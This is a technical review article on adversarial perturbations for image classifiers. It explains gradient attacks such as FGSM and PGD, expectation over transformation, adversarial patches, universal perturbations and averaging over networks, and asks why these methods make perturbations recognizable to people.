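# Why transformation robustness and generative priors make adversarial perturbations human-interpretable

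## How adversarial perturbations are computed and why most look like noise

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, found by optimization, that makes a classifier give a wrong answer, or a particular answer the attacker chose. Most research concerns photographs. Adding a pattern too slight for people to notice can make a classifier mislabel a picture it had labelled correctly, often with high confidence. Researchers first described the effect in deep neural networks more than a decade ago, and nobody has yet eliminated it. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reports that even the best networks are still far less robust than human vision.

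A typical adversarial perturbation, magnified until it is visible, looks like coloured static. In a minority, a person can pick out eyes, fur or the outline of an object. Researchers produce these recognisable perturbations by requiring them to fool the classifier even when the image shifts or rotates, by suppressing fine detail, by searching through a network that generates realistic images, or by attacking a classifier trained on adversarial examples. It is hard to judge what they reveal about a classifier without knowing how the noisy kind arises.

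### The search for a perturbation

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A colour picture 224 pixels on a side has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 of them, usually scaled to run from 0 to 1. The classifier computes one score per class from this list and predicts the class with the highest score. Training adjusts the classifier's parameters θ to lower a loss L(θ, x, y), a number that is large when the classifier gives little probability to the correct label y of image x.

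Training a classifier involves computing how the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly. Extending the same calculation back to the input gives the input gradient, which is how much the loss would change per unit change in each pixel. An attacker can use this gradient to decide whether to raise or lower each pixel's value. In an untargeted attack, the attacker increases the loss on the correct label to cause any wrong answer. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a label t and decreases the loss on t.

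Attacks limit the size of the perturbation to ε, because otherwise the attacker could paste in a picture of the target class. An L-infinity limit applies to the change in each pixel value. For small benchmark images it is usually 8/255, or eight steps on the 256-level brightness scale of an ordinary image file. An L2 limit applies to the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so the attacker can concentrate the change in a few pixels or spread it over all of them.

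The fastest attack, described in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), takes one step. It changes each value of the input x by the maximum allowed amount ε, in the direction given by the sign of the loss gradient, to produce x + ε · sign(∇ₓL). An ε of 0.007 was enough to change the output of GoogLeNet, an image classifier of that time. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes that the attacker must then clip the result to keep every value within the valid range for an image.

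Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps instead. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the reference attack, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes it as the standard benchmark. Each step is

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign( ∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y) ) )

Here xₜ is the image after t steps, α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which moves any value outside the budget back to its edge. With a budget of 8/255 and a step size of 2/255, a gradient of +0.0003 raises a pixel value from its original 0.500 to about 0.508. A gradient of +3 would raise it by the same amount, because the step uses only the gradient's sign. Four steps in one direction bring the value to about 0.531, the edge of the budget, and the projection would cancel a fifth. Each step changes all 150,528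 values at once, and the attacker then recomputes the gradient at the new image and repeats. For a targeted attack, the target label t replaces y and the step is subtracted. For an L2 budget, the attacker usually follows the gradient itself, rescaled to a fixed length, and the projection shrinks the whole change if its length exceeds the budget.

This unconstrained search applies gradient steps directly to pixels, limited at most by a size budget and the valid pixel range. No term in the formula favours smooth changes over jagged ones, or shaped changes over shapeless ones.

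### Small changes that all push the same way

A toy classifier shows why such a search can succeed with very small changes. Suppose the score for one class is a weighted sum of the image's 150,528 values, every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and each value changes by 1/255, a single brightness level. If every change has the same sign as its weight, each one adds 0.01/255 to the score, for a total of 150,528 × 0.01/255, or about 5.9. If the signs are random instead, most of the contributions cancel, and the score typically moves by only about √150,528 × 0.01/255, or 0.015.

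Both changes are the same size under either budget. But in a classifier that uses softmax to convert scores to probabilities, adding 5.9 to one class's score multiplies its odds against any other class by about 365, while adding 0.015 raises them by 1.5%. This is why a classifier can still label a photograph correctly after a lot of random noise is added, yet mislabel it after a much fainter computed pattern is added. Goodfellow and colleagues show that a linear score with n inputs, an average weight size of m and a budget of ε per input can change by εmn. They also saw the gap between aligned and random changes in a real network, where training on random noise of the attack's size hardly helped. The error rate on attacked digits was 89.4% without this training and 86.2% or 90.4% with it, depending on the kind of noise.

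The effective pattern in the toy case copies the signs of the weights. If positive and negative weights alternate irregularly across the image, the pattern looks like static but is still fully effective. People recognize things in an image because neighbouring pixels vary together over some area. The weighted sum doesn't depend on this, because rearranging the pixels leaves it unchanged as long as the weights move with them.

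The linear account is exact for logistic regression, which is little more than a weighted sum. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and it misclassified 1.6% of the images. Adding the sign pattern of its weights, with a limit of 0.25 on the 0-to-1 pixel scale, raised the error to 99%. They judged that people could not readily connect the pattern with the difference between a 3 and a 7. This is partly due to the L-infinity limit, under which the best change moves every pixel by the full ε. A weight close to zero, whose sign may be an accident of training, therefore produces as strong a mark as the weights that most affect the decision. Under an L2 limit, the best change is proportional to the weights, so near-zero weights leave only faint marks. The choice of limit thus affects how a perturbation looks even before any rule is added to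 make it readable.

Deep networks are not weighted sums, so the linear account fits them only in part. A network built from ReLU units is linear in pieces, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) computed exactly where those pieces begin and end along a line through image space. It found that an image and its attacked version lie on different pieces, whereas they should share one if the linear account were literally true. The network was also markedly less linear along the attack direction than along a random one. Small effects still accumulate in deep networks, however. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proved that for many standard architectures, before any training, vulnerability to small changes grows with the square root of the number of inputs. This growth is slower than the toy example suggests, because typical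 gradient entries get smaller as inputs are added, but doubling an image's width and height still doubles the vulnerability.

There are also many solutions for the search to find in a deep network. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. For each image, the runs reached nearly identical final loss values but ended at distinct points, and the directions to those points were close to 90 degrees apart. A single image therefore has many perturbations that are about equally good but have almost nothing in common. This fits the finding of Salvatore and colleagues that the images a standard classifier confidently assigns to one class vary along more than 130,000 of the 150,528 available dimensions. A few of those perturbations might resemble something, but nothing directs an unconstrained search toward them.

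### Patterns that predict the label but that people do not notice

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argued that much of this noise is real information about the classes, not just the result of accidental weights that happen to line up. The paper defines a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to average zero. With two classes labelled +1 and −1, a feature is useful if y · f(x) is positive on average, so that it tends to agree with the label. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive even after an adversary has made the worst allowed change to each image. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust, because a small change can make it disagree with the true label. Ordinary training rewards any feature that predicts the label, so if a faint texture separates cats from dogs as well as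 ears do, it counts for as much.

Their main experiment tested whether perturbations contain such features. The experimenters started with a standard model, a classifier trained on ordinary data. For each training image, they chose a wrong class t and used PGD to find a small change that made the model classify the image as t. They saved the altered image with the label t. To a person, the resulting dataset looks mislabelled, since a picture of a dog that looks just like the original might be labelled "cat". They then trained a new classifier from scratch on only this dataset and tested it on normal images with their correct labels.

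The budgets were small. On CIFAR-10, which has 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes, the L2 limit was 0.5, or just over two brightness levels per value if spread evenly. When the wrong labels were picked at random, the new classifier got 63.3% of the normal test images right, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for ordinary training. On a version of ImageNet's photographs grouped into nine broad animal classes, it got 87.9% right, compared with 96.6% for ordinary training.

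Follow-up work found that the perturbations also contained small visible traces of cat or dog, which the classifier could have learned from. The harder version of the experiment is less open to this explanation. In that version, t was always the next class on the list after the true one, so what a person could see in the images was consistently paired with the wrong label. A classifier that had learned only the visible content would have been wrong on practically every normal test image, but the new classifier scored 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the photographs.

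The result has held up, but it doesn't apply to all perturbations. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated both versions on CIFAR-10 and got accuracies of 62.0% and 33.4%. They also used a method Preetum Nakkiran proposed in 2019 to build perturbations that fool one classifier but not identically trained copies of it. Training on those gave 11.3% and 7.8%, about the same as guessing. So some perturbations exploit predictive patterns in the data, while others, which Crawford and colleagues call adversarial bugs, exploit quirks of a single trained network. The bugs are also fragile: in the paper's tests, the random flips, crops, small rotations and colour shifts used in training undid about 86% of them, while 95% of ordinary PGD perturbations survived.

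The share of each sort depends on the budget. Crawford and colleagues trained four more copies of a standard CIFAR-10 classifier from different random starts. They measured how far each successful perturbation moved the copies' combined output, relative to the typical distance between genuine images of the two classes. About 40% of successful perturbations moved it by less than a tenth of that distance at a budget of 3/255, but only 0.2% did at 8/255. So at 8/255, the budget most researchers use, the noise-like perturbations for a standard model consist mostly of patterns that other classifiers trained on the same data also respond to.

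Researchers still dispute whether such patterns should be called "features". *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li et al., 2023) found them largely useless to networks that learn without labels, and concluded that they are shortcuts peculiar to one style of training. This narrows the claim that they are features, but the relabelling result still holds for classifiers trained with labels, which are the ones under attack. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) argues instead that the perturbations do contain content people can identify, and that this content partly explains why training on the wrong labels works. If so, the distinction between what people can see and what the classifier uses is less sharp than the 2019 paper suggested.

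### Grid patterns from the architecture

Some of the noise comes from the classifier's architecture rather than from the images or what the classifier has learned. Most image classifiers shrink the picture as they process it, often with convolutions or pooling. A convolution slides a small grid of weights over the image and computes a weighted sum at each stop. With a stride of 2, it moves two pixels at a time, which halves the width and height. Pooling replaces each small block of values with its maximum or average. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) pointed out in *Feature Visualization* that each such operation adds a checkerboard pattern to the gradient as it is calculated backward through the network.

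*Smooth Deep Saliency* (Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with a 16-by-16 image and a 2-by-2 filter that has three weights of 1 and one of −1. The filter moves two pixels at a time, so each pixel falls under exactly one weight. The gradient of the summed output is therefore 1, 1, 1, −1 in every 2-by-2 block, a regular lattice of dots that would be the same for any image. A filter with a single weight that moves two positions at a time skips three quarters of the positions, and *Model Stitching and Visualization How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time* (2023) explains that those positions receive no gradient through it. ResNet-34 and ResNet-50, two widely used classifiers, both contain single-weight filters of this kind.

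In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) followed the gradient back through a full-size network, ResNet-50, and found that its share of fine detail (high frequencies) jumped at each max-pooling operation. An untrained copy of the network showed much the same jumps, so learning cannot be the cause. The fine detail dropped clearly when they replaced max-pooling with average-pooling, which divides the gradient evenly over a block instead of sending all of it to one pixel. They also found that the gradient still predicted the network's response to small changes almost as well after they removed its high frequencies. But a perturbation computed from the full gradient matches the fine detail by construction, so it can get some of its effect from that detail.

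Newer architectures change the texture of adversarial perturbations but are still vulnerable to them. *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples* (2020) traces part of the fine detail to the small size of convolution filters, because a filter confined to a few pixels cannot also be confined to a narrow band of frequencies. Vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and relate them to one another, showed much less bias toward high frequencies but were about as easy to attack as convolutional networks. Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DAVE*, also describe grid-like artifacts in transformer gradients, caused by the patches and by how the network routes information between them.

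Taking a gradient also amplifies the parts of a function that vary quickly, as *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) states in a theorem. A ripple of 0.001 · sin(1000x) in a classifier's output never changes the output by more than 0.001, but its slope reaches 1. Ripples too small to affect any answer can therefore dominate the gradient at a given image.

Architecture does not explain all of the noise, however. The logistic regression on 3s and 7s had no strides, pooling or ripples, and its best perturbation was still unreadable.

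### Recognizable and diagnostic

When people call a perturbation interpretable, they may mean that it is recognizable, so people can name what they see in it, or that it is diagnostic, so its description correctly predicts how the classifier treats new images. A perturbation can be diagnostic without being recognizable. For example, no one can say what the pattern that defeated the digit classifier depicts, but adding it to new 3s and 7s has a predictable effect on nearly all of them.

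People can also recognize a perturbation and still be wrong about what the classifier responds to, and this case is more misleading. Suppose an attacker makes a classifier label a street scene "dog", and the magnified perturbation shows eyes and the top of a furry head. Anyone would recognize a dog and predict that the classifier responds to dogs' faces. But suppose the classifier actually responds to fur, so it still outputs "dog" when the faces are covered and also labels a brown shag rug "dog". The prediction would then be wrong, even though the perturbation was easy to recognize.

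That attack is invented, but Olah and colleagues documented the same mistake with a single neuron in GoogLeNet. They synthesized an image that strongly activated the neuron, and it looked like the top of a dog's head, with eyes and downward curves. When they had the search produce several different images, some had no eyes and one had upward curves. Photographs that activated the neuron showed that it responded mostly to fur texture, and one was of a spoon with a similar colour and texture. The search that produced their image works on the same principle as an attack on a classifier's answer, and people can read too much into either result in the same way.

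Olah and colleagues also got high-frequency noise until they restricted their search to get readable images. Besides optimizing the classifier's output, a constrained search favours or allows only certain images, through transformations, smoothness, scale or a generator. Its prior is the set of restrictions and biases built into it apart from the classifier. Priors make pictures clearer, but Ilyas and colleagues object that they do so partly by hiding patterns that a standard model really uses. A strong prior can also add content of its own. For example, a search confined to realistic photographs will return something photograph-like even if the classifier responds only to a texture. So when a constrained search returns a recognizable dog, the dog may come from the classifier, the search, or both, and the picture alone is not enough to tell how much each contributed.

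## Perturbations that must work across many transformations, images or models

An ordinary adversarial perturbation only has to work on one image and one network, and it often fails when either changes. An attacker can also require it to fool the classifier after the image is rotated, when added to a different image, or on a network the attacker has never seen. To meet any of these requirements, the attacker replaces the single gradient of an ordinary attack with an average of many, which keeps what the gradients share and cancels much of the rest. The resulting perturbations are more often recognizable. How often depends on what the attacker averages over and how large the perturbation can be.

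### Expectation over transformation

The original reason for averaging was practical. If someone prints an ordinary adversarial image and photographs it from a different angle, the classifier often gets it right again. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, dealt with this by putting the angle, the lighting and the camera noise inside the search. The attacker picks a range of random transformations T and searches for one altered image x′ that does well on average over all of them. They named the method expectation over transformation (EOT). It looks for the x′ that maximizes

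E[ log P(t | T(x′)) − λ · ‖LAB(T(x′)) − LAB(T(x))‖₂ ]

Here E is the average over T, x is the original image and t is the target label. The first term rewards a high probability for the target. The second penalises visible change, with weight λ. LAB is a colour space in which equal distances look roughly equally different to people, so LAB distance is a better guide to what a viewer notices than distance in raw pixel values. The penalty compares the two images after the transformation because the classifier receives them in that form. This matters most for solid objects, where x is the pattern painted on the surface and T(x) is a picture of the painted object from some angle.

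Nobody can compute this average exactly, since there are infinitely many rotations and shifts, so the search draws new random transformations at every step, computes a gradient through each one and follows the mean gradient. A pattern that works only at a few angles gains little, because the next step will probably use other angles. The experiments on solid objects used 40 views per step and reused up to 80% of them in the next step, since computing a new view is slow. For a fixed pose, every pixel in the object's image is a weighted sum of pixels in the painted pattern plus a constant, so the gradient with respect to the pattern is easy to compute.

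They tested EOT on InceptionV3, a standard model trained on ImageNet. They altered 1,000 photographs, each with a random target label, to withstand combinations of rotation by up to 22.5 degrees either way, rescaling by a factor of 0.9 to 1.4, shifts within the frame, small brightness changes and noise. Over 1,000 new transformations of each altered image, the classifier gave the target label 96.4% of the time on average and the correct label 0.9% of the time. It had labelled transformed copies of the original photographs correctly 70.0% of the time. On ten simulated objects, 200 painted patterns produced the target label 83.4% of the time on average, though the rate varied widely between patterns. They then 3D-printed a turtle with "rifle" as its target and photographed it 100 times from different viewpoints. The model classified 82 of the photographs as a rifle and only 2 as a kind of turtle.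 It classified a printed baseball as its target, "espresso", in 59 of 100 photographs.

When the turtle was not classified as a rifle, the most common labels were "revolver", "holster" and "assault rifle", and the baseball was often classified as "coffee" or "bakery". So the patterns seem to have carried evidence that related classes share, rather than only affecting one output.

Perturbations had to be larger to survive a wider range of transformations. An image that had to survive only rotations of up to 30 degrees needed less change than one that had to survive rotation, shifting and rescaling together, and the painted objects generally needed more than the flat images. Some transformations defeat any perturbation. For example, replacing every pixel with a random value erases everything the attacker changed.

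Some of these larger perturbations contain shapes. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, point to an early EOT example in which a classifier labels a photograph of a cat "computer" from many angles and people can make out computer-like parts. But Athalye and colleagues describe many of their images as indistinguishable from the originals. Working out what the averaging removes helps explain why EOT produces shapes only sometimes.

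### What averaging over shifts removes

Take the simplest transformation, a shift T that moves the whole image a few pixels, with pixels that leave one edge coming back in at the other. Let f be the classifier's score for the target class. To find out how x should change so that the shifted image scores higher, the search goes through three operations:

1. Shift the image to get Tx.
2. Compute the input gradient there, ∇f(Tx).
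3. Shift that gradient back, so that each entry lines up with the pixel of x it refers to. This gives T⁻¹∇f(Tx).

EOT follows the average over all the shifts, E[T⁻¹∇f(Tx)].

Averaging the gradient over shifts does not necessarily blur it and remove fine detail. Suppose the classifier were exactly shift-invariant, so that f(Tx) = f(x) for every image x and shift T. Brightening a pixel of x would then have the same effect as brightening the matching pixel of Tx, so T⁻¹∇f(Tx) would equal ∇f(x) for every shift. Every term in the average would be the same, and averaging would leave the gradient unchanged. If the classifier responded to a texture one pixel wide, that texture would still appear in the averaged gradient.

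So averaging over shifts removes the part of the gradient that stays with the pixel grid when the image moves. Real classifiers have plenty of this because of their strides and pooling. Suppose the gradient contains a pattern of +1, −1, +1, −1 along each row that stays put wherever the image is. With a shift of 0 pixels it contributes +1, −1, +1, −1. With a shift of 1 pixel, shifting back turns it into −1, +1, −1, +1. The average of the two is zero. A smooth wave that repeats every 16 pixels hardly changes when it moves by one pixel, so the average keeps 98% of its height. In general, averaging over shifts of 0 and 1 pixel leaves a fraction cos(π/P) of a grid-fixed wave with a period of P pixels. A wider range of shifts also removes coarser patterns:

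| Period of the grid-fixed wave | Left after shifts of 0 and 1 pixel | Left after shifts of 0 to 7 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 2 pixels | 0% | 0% |
| 4 pixels | 71% | 0% |
| 16 pixels | 98% | 64% |
| 64 pixels | over 99% | 97% |

A two-pixel stride can produce a lattice with values of 1, 1, 1 and −1 in every 2-by-2 block. Averaging over shifts of 0 and 1 pixel, both horizontally and vertically, also removes this lattice, leaving a uniform 0.5. Another part of the gradient changes erratically from one shift to the next, following neither the grid nor the image. If these changes are independent, averaging over 100 shifts reduces this part to about a tenth of its size.

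Rotation and rescaling actually blur the image. After a rotation, most pixels land between grid positions, so the software computes each new pixel from its neighbours. For example, if a half-pixel shift makes each new pixel the mean of two old ones, the alternating pattern vanishes before it reaches the classifier, while the 16-pixel wave again keeps 98% of its height. This would happen even with a perfectly shift-invariant classifier. The preference for coarse patterns here comes from the attacker's choice of transformations, so it is part of the prior and is not evidence of what the classifier has learned.

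Fendley, Lennon and colleagues (2020), in *Jacks of All Trades, Masters Of None*, studied how the choice of transformations affects adversarial patches, which are small printed patterns that an attacker places in a scene. They optimized patches for 100 target classes against ResNet-50 while varying the range of sizes or rotations in the search. Patches optimized at large sizes were more likely to work at small sizes than the other way round. In their explanation, a large patch forces the search to put less weight on individual pixels, so it finds patterns that remain when the patch shrinks. Widening the range of rotations lowered a patch's success at its best angle but raised its average over all angles.

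The attacker's step rule can undo some of the filtering. If each step uses only the gradient's sign, as under an L-infinity limit, a gradient entry that averaging has cut to 2% of its size still moves its pixel by a full step. The entry stops affecting the perturbation only if it reaches zero or a stronger signal outweighs it.

### Averaging over noise

Random noise is one of the transformations in EOT, but it filters differently. Adding Gaussian noise η moves no pixels, so there is nothing to shift back, and the averaged gradient is simply E[∇f(x + η)]. Taking a gradient and taking an average can be done in either order, an identity that Xiao and Zheng (2019), in *One Man's Trash is Another Man's Treasure*, state for EOT in general. The averaged gradient therefore equals the gradient of E[f(x + η)]. This is a smoothed classifier, whose score for an image is the original classifier's average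 score over many noisy copies of it. (Training a network on noisy copies is a separate step, which changes the network as well as the search.)

Smoothing flattens small ripples in the score that can dominate its gradient. For example, the ripple 0.001 · sin(1000x) has a maximum slope of 1. Smoothing with noise of standard deviation 0.005, a little more than one brightness level, multiplies the ripple's height by e^(−12.5) and reduces its maximum slope to below 0.000004. A slowly varying component, such as sin(x), keeps almost all of its slope.

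This smoothing averages over neighbouring images, not neighbouring pixels. The difference is clearest in logistic regression, where the gradient of the score is the same list of weights for every image. Averaging over noisy copies therefore leaves the unreadable pattern that separates handwritten 3s from 7s unchanged. Averaging over shifts would blur that pattern, because each weight belongs to a fixed pixel position. In a deep network, averaging over noise removes ripples and averaging over shifts removes grid patterns, but neither removes a fine texture that the network responds to wherever it appears.

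Requiring a perturbation to survive transformations makes it more likely to be readable but doesn't guarantee it, because a coarse blotch survives shifting and noise as well as the outline of an ear does. With a tight budget or a heavy penalty on visible change, EOT can return an image that fools the classifier from every angle while looking untouched. Magnifying the change might still reveal something recognizable, but Athalye and colleagues measured only the classifier's labels and the colour distance, neither of which shows what a person would see.

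### Patches that must work in any scene

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, extended the average to the images themselves. They gave up on hiding the change. Their patch completely replaces a small part of the picture, and the search maximizes

E[ log P(t | A(p, x, l, T)) ]

where A transforms the patch p by T and pastes it onto image x at location l. The average runs over random images, locations and transformations. Since the background keeps changing, the patch can't depend on anything around it or underneath it. In EOT for a single image, the perturbation moves together with the photograph and can exploit its details, such as an edge that is easy to break up. A patch has to bring all of its own evidence.

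In their best-known demonstration, the network VGG16 labels a photograph of a table with a banana and a notebook as "banana" with 97% confidence. With a printed patch on the table, the label changes to "toaster" with 99% confidence. As a control, they pasted in a picture of an actual toaster, which was much less effective than the patch at fooling networks. They argue that a network trained to give one label per image learns to find the most salient object in it, and that the patch is more salient to the network than any real object.

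Elsayed and colleagues say the patch has toaster-like features, while *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* says it does not look like a real object. Both can be true, since a pattern may have toaster-like parts without looking like a whole toaster. Even if people would recognize the patch as a toaster, this would not show that EOT alone was responsible. The search for the printed patch averaged over transformations, backgrounds and five networks at once, with no limit on contrast, and any of these could have contributed to its appearance.

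The patch also didn't need to look like a toaster. When the experimenters kept it close to a tie-dye pattern and cut it into the shape of a peace sign, it kept much of its effectiveness. The networks evidently classify many patterns as a toaster, and an unconstrained patch search finds only one of them.

### Faint patterns that must work on any photograph

A universal perturbation covers the whole image faintly and has to work on many photographs. *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (Park, Wei and colleagues, 2021) compared targeted universal perturbations with ordinary ones, using the same network, budget and PGD method for both. Its standard model was a ResNet-18 that sorted ImageNet photographs into ten broad classes such as bird, dog and truck. When magnified, the ordinary perturbations looked like noise, while the universal ones contained birds, the heads of dogs and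 cats, mushrooms, and outlines of cars and trucks.

The search used no random shifts, so averaging over photographs must have produced the clear shapes. Any part of the gradient that depends on one photograph has no consistent sign across the others, so averaging over 64 photographs shrinks it to about an eighth of its size. This fits the finding that clear shapes appeared only with about 64 or more photographs. When the experimenters instead used altered copies of a single photograph, the patterns were similar in character but fainter.

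Park and colleagues then tested whether the recognizable parts of each perturbation were the parts that fooled the network. They cut 64 random squares, each 80 pixels wide, out of each perturbation and tested every square alone. The most successful squares were the easiest to identify with the target class. This held after they scaled all the squares to equal strength, so differences in strength don't explain the result. The experimenters judged the resemblance themselves, which is a weaker measure than a blind naming test, but the result does show that the visible bird affects the classifier's output.

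Under an L-infinity limit, large areas of the perturbation showed nothing recognizable and had little effect alone, but they contributed in combination with the rest. Blanking these areas or covering them with copies of the most effective square made the perturbation work less well. Describing such a perturbation as "a bird's head" would therefore leave out part of what makes it work.

The universal perturbations also still had some success when the experimenters shifted them more than eight pixels across the photograph, whereas ordinary perturbations fell to the chance level of 10%. The paper suggests this is because birds can appear anywhere in a photograph, so a perturbation δ that works on nearly all images should also work on a shifted image Tx. If the classifier is roughly shift-invariant, shifting the sum Tx + δ back should leave the answer unchanged. This gives x + T⁻¹δ, the original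 image with a shifted perturbation, so the shifted perturbation should work too. The variety of photographs thus acts as an implicit set of transformations, even when the attacker doesn't specify any.

Athalye and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that universal perturbations are not inherently robust to transformation. Xu and Singh (2022), in *Robust Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, reached the same conclusion with combinations of rotation, scaling, shearing, shifting and contrast changes. They built a search that averages over photographs and transformations together, using 738 random transformations at a time. They took that number from a bound on sampling error, which gives the estimated success rate a 95% chance of being within 5 percentage points of the true one. The resulting perturbations were up to 23% more robust than those from earlier methods, and Xu and Singh describe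 them as imperceptible. This is another case in which a perturbation can survive many transformations without becoming visible in the photograph.

### Readable patterns carry less of the predictive signal

Park and colleagues also repeated the relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues with universal perturbations, which are more recognizable than ordinary ones. A new network trained on universal perturbations classified 23.2% of normal test photographs correctly, compared with 74.5% for one trained on ordinary perturbations and 10% for guessing.

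The new network's accuracy started to fall well before the shapes became clear. It fell to 57.1% when each perturbation had to work on two photographs, 34.3% with 16 and 19.1% with 256. Ordinary perturbations at half strength gave 76.6%, so the drop with two photographs can't be explained by each one getting half the budget. The experimenters suggest that a shared perturbation is a different sort of pattern because it has to interact with different non-robust features in different photographs.

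Averaging therefore gives a cleaner but incomplete picture of what the network uses, because it keeps the few cues that work on almost any background and discards many that predict the class in a particular photograph.

Another of their tests suggests that robust models don't necessarily use the cues people can recognize. They took a universal perturbation toward "bird", computed on the standard model, in which people could recognize a faint bird's head. As they made it stronger, the standard model answered "bird" more and more often. A robust model did not respond to it at any strength, although it did respond to a perturbation computed on the robust model itself.

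### Class features with help from a mask

*Attack to Explain Deep Representation* (Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues, 2020) made the strongest claim for averaging over images. It argues that a perturbation computed for one photograph reflects that photograph's peculiarities, so its noisy look is weak evidence that the network sees differently from people. The search should find one pattern that pushes many different photographs toward the target. The experimenters drew 256 ImageNet photographs from outside the target class and followed averaged gradients until the mean probability of the target reached 80%. Patterns resembling the target class emerged for VGG-16, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and MobileNet-V2. They can't have copied the target's shape from the photographs, because none of the photographs belonged to that class.

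The sharpest pictures needed one more operation. The experimenters fed the perturbation alone into the network's convolutional layers and averaged the outputs into a coarse map of where the network responded. They used this map as a mask, setting everything outside the strongest areas to zero and multiplying the rest by five, and repeated this every 50 steps for 300 steps. In their view this adds no outside preference, because the map comes from the network, but that is only partly convincing. The network's responses determine which areas are strongest, but the rule that a perturbation should consist of a few concentrated regions comes from the search, and people recognize an object more easily in a few clear regions than in a faint pattern spread over the whole frame. The target-like patterns had begun to appear before the mask was applied, so the mask can't fully explain them, but it does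 explain some of their clarity.

Jalwana and colleagues also tested perturbations made with one network on other networks, which often assigned them to the intended class with high confidence. The patterns are therefore not specific to one network. This result doesn't show whether people could name the patterns without knowing the target, and the evidence on that comes from averaging over networks.

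### Averaging over networks

*Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* starts from the idea that a single network's perturbation is hard to interpret because it contains noise and shows only the parts of the object that the network learned. If the noise and the parts differ between networks, averaging the perturbations should cancel the noise and combine the parts. The experimenters attacked 270 networks of many designs, using 200 ImageNet photographs from 20 classes. For each photograph, they gave every network ten slightly noisy copies and averaged the resulting 2,700 perturbations into one.

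They then showed people the averaged perturbations from untargeted attacks and asked them to choose from the 20 class names. Twelve participants saw each set of 50 perturbations. After the experimenters dropped the best and worst scores in each set, participants chose the original photograph's class 80.7% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. VGG-16, which was not among the 270 models, classified 56.0% of the same perturbations correctly. When the perturbations came from a single ResNet-50, VGG-16 classified 5.5% correctly, close to the guessing rate.

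People named the object already in the photograph, not the class to which the networks had switched. The paper attributes this to a masking effect. An untargeted attack has to lower the score of the correct class, and it can do so by subtracting some of what supports that class. The averaged perturbation for a shark is thus a faint negative of a shark, which the experimenters inverted for display. They didn't clip pixel values to the valid range, because clipping prevents white pixels from getting brighter and would by itself copy some of the photograph into the perturbation.

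Targeted attacks can instead show a generation effect, where the perturbation adds parts of the target class. When a photograph of a hen was attacked with "cock" as the target, the comb became larger and redder. A Siamese cat attacked toward "tiger" turned more orange and gained stronger stripes. The experimenters chose these pairs because the classes are closely related. There are many ways to make a car look like a snake, so different networks produce different changes, which cancel out when averaged. *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations* (Menn, Feng and Lee, 2022), an earlier version of the study, similarly explains that masking is easier to see because the features of an object in the photograph are in the same place for every network. Averaging over networks therefore favours shapes already in the photograph.

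Several controls suggest that the method did not create the shapes. The shapes remained, though less distinct, when the experimenters averaged the 270 perturbations without adding noise. They also appeared with two attacks that find perturbations by random trial and use no gradients, so the grid patterns that strides and pooling leave in a gradient couldn't enter these attacks directly. Different attack methods also agreed more after averaging. Within the object's outline, the cosine similarity between their perturbations (1 for identical patterns, 0 for unrelated ones) was 0.13 to 0.31 for a single network and 0.43 to 0.64 for the average with noise.

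### Does the readable part do the fooling?

The experimenters reduced each averaged perturbation to its signs and set its strength to 0.02 on the 0-to-1 pixel scale. Four networks not used in the averaging labelled 81.8% of the clean photographs correctly, but only 13.2% of the attacked ones. With random noise of the same strength, they labelled 82.0% correctly.

The contour test used hand-drawn outlines of the objects to split each perturbation into the part on the object and the part on the background. The object part alone cut accuracy to between 32.2% and 37.0%, depending on the attack, while the background part alone left it between 60.6% and 69.0%, even though the background covers more of the picture. In the version without added noise, raising the strength to five times the original brought accuracy down to 11.3% with the object part, but never below about 61% with the background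 part.

The paper concludes that features people can identify are a key reason networks fail. The contour test supports only the narrower claim that changes on the object do more damage than changes elsewhere. The object region contains both the recognizable shape and any unreadable texture the perturbation has there, and the test removes or keeps them together. A classifier that used only the fine texture of a shark's skin would give a similar result.

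The averaged perturbation captures features that 270 networks share, which may differ from those any one network relies on. A perturbation computed on ResNet-50 alone cut that network's accuracy to zero, while the averaged one left it at 13.0%. On the other three test networks, the averaged perturbation did more damage, cutting accuracy to 16.5% or lower, compared with 58.5% to 67.5% for the ResNet-50 perturbation. The shared, readable part of a perturbation is therefore much better for attacking an unknown network, but the unreadable part specific to one network still helps when attacking that network.

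### Perturbations that influence people

In naming tests, people say what they see in a magnified perturbation. Elsayed and colleagues instead tested whether a perturbation changes what people see in the photograph. They attacked ten networks at once and put a "retinal layer" in front of each, which blurred the image increasingly away from the centre, as the eye does. This kept the search from using up the allowed change on detail that no viewer could see. Each pixel could change by up to 32 brightness levels, four times the usual 8, but still little enough that people with unlimited viewing time generally saw the original object.

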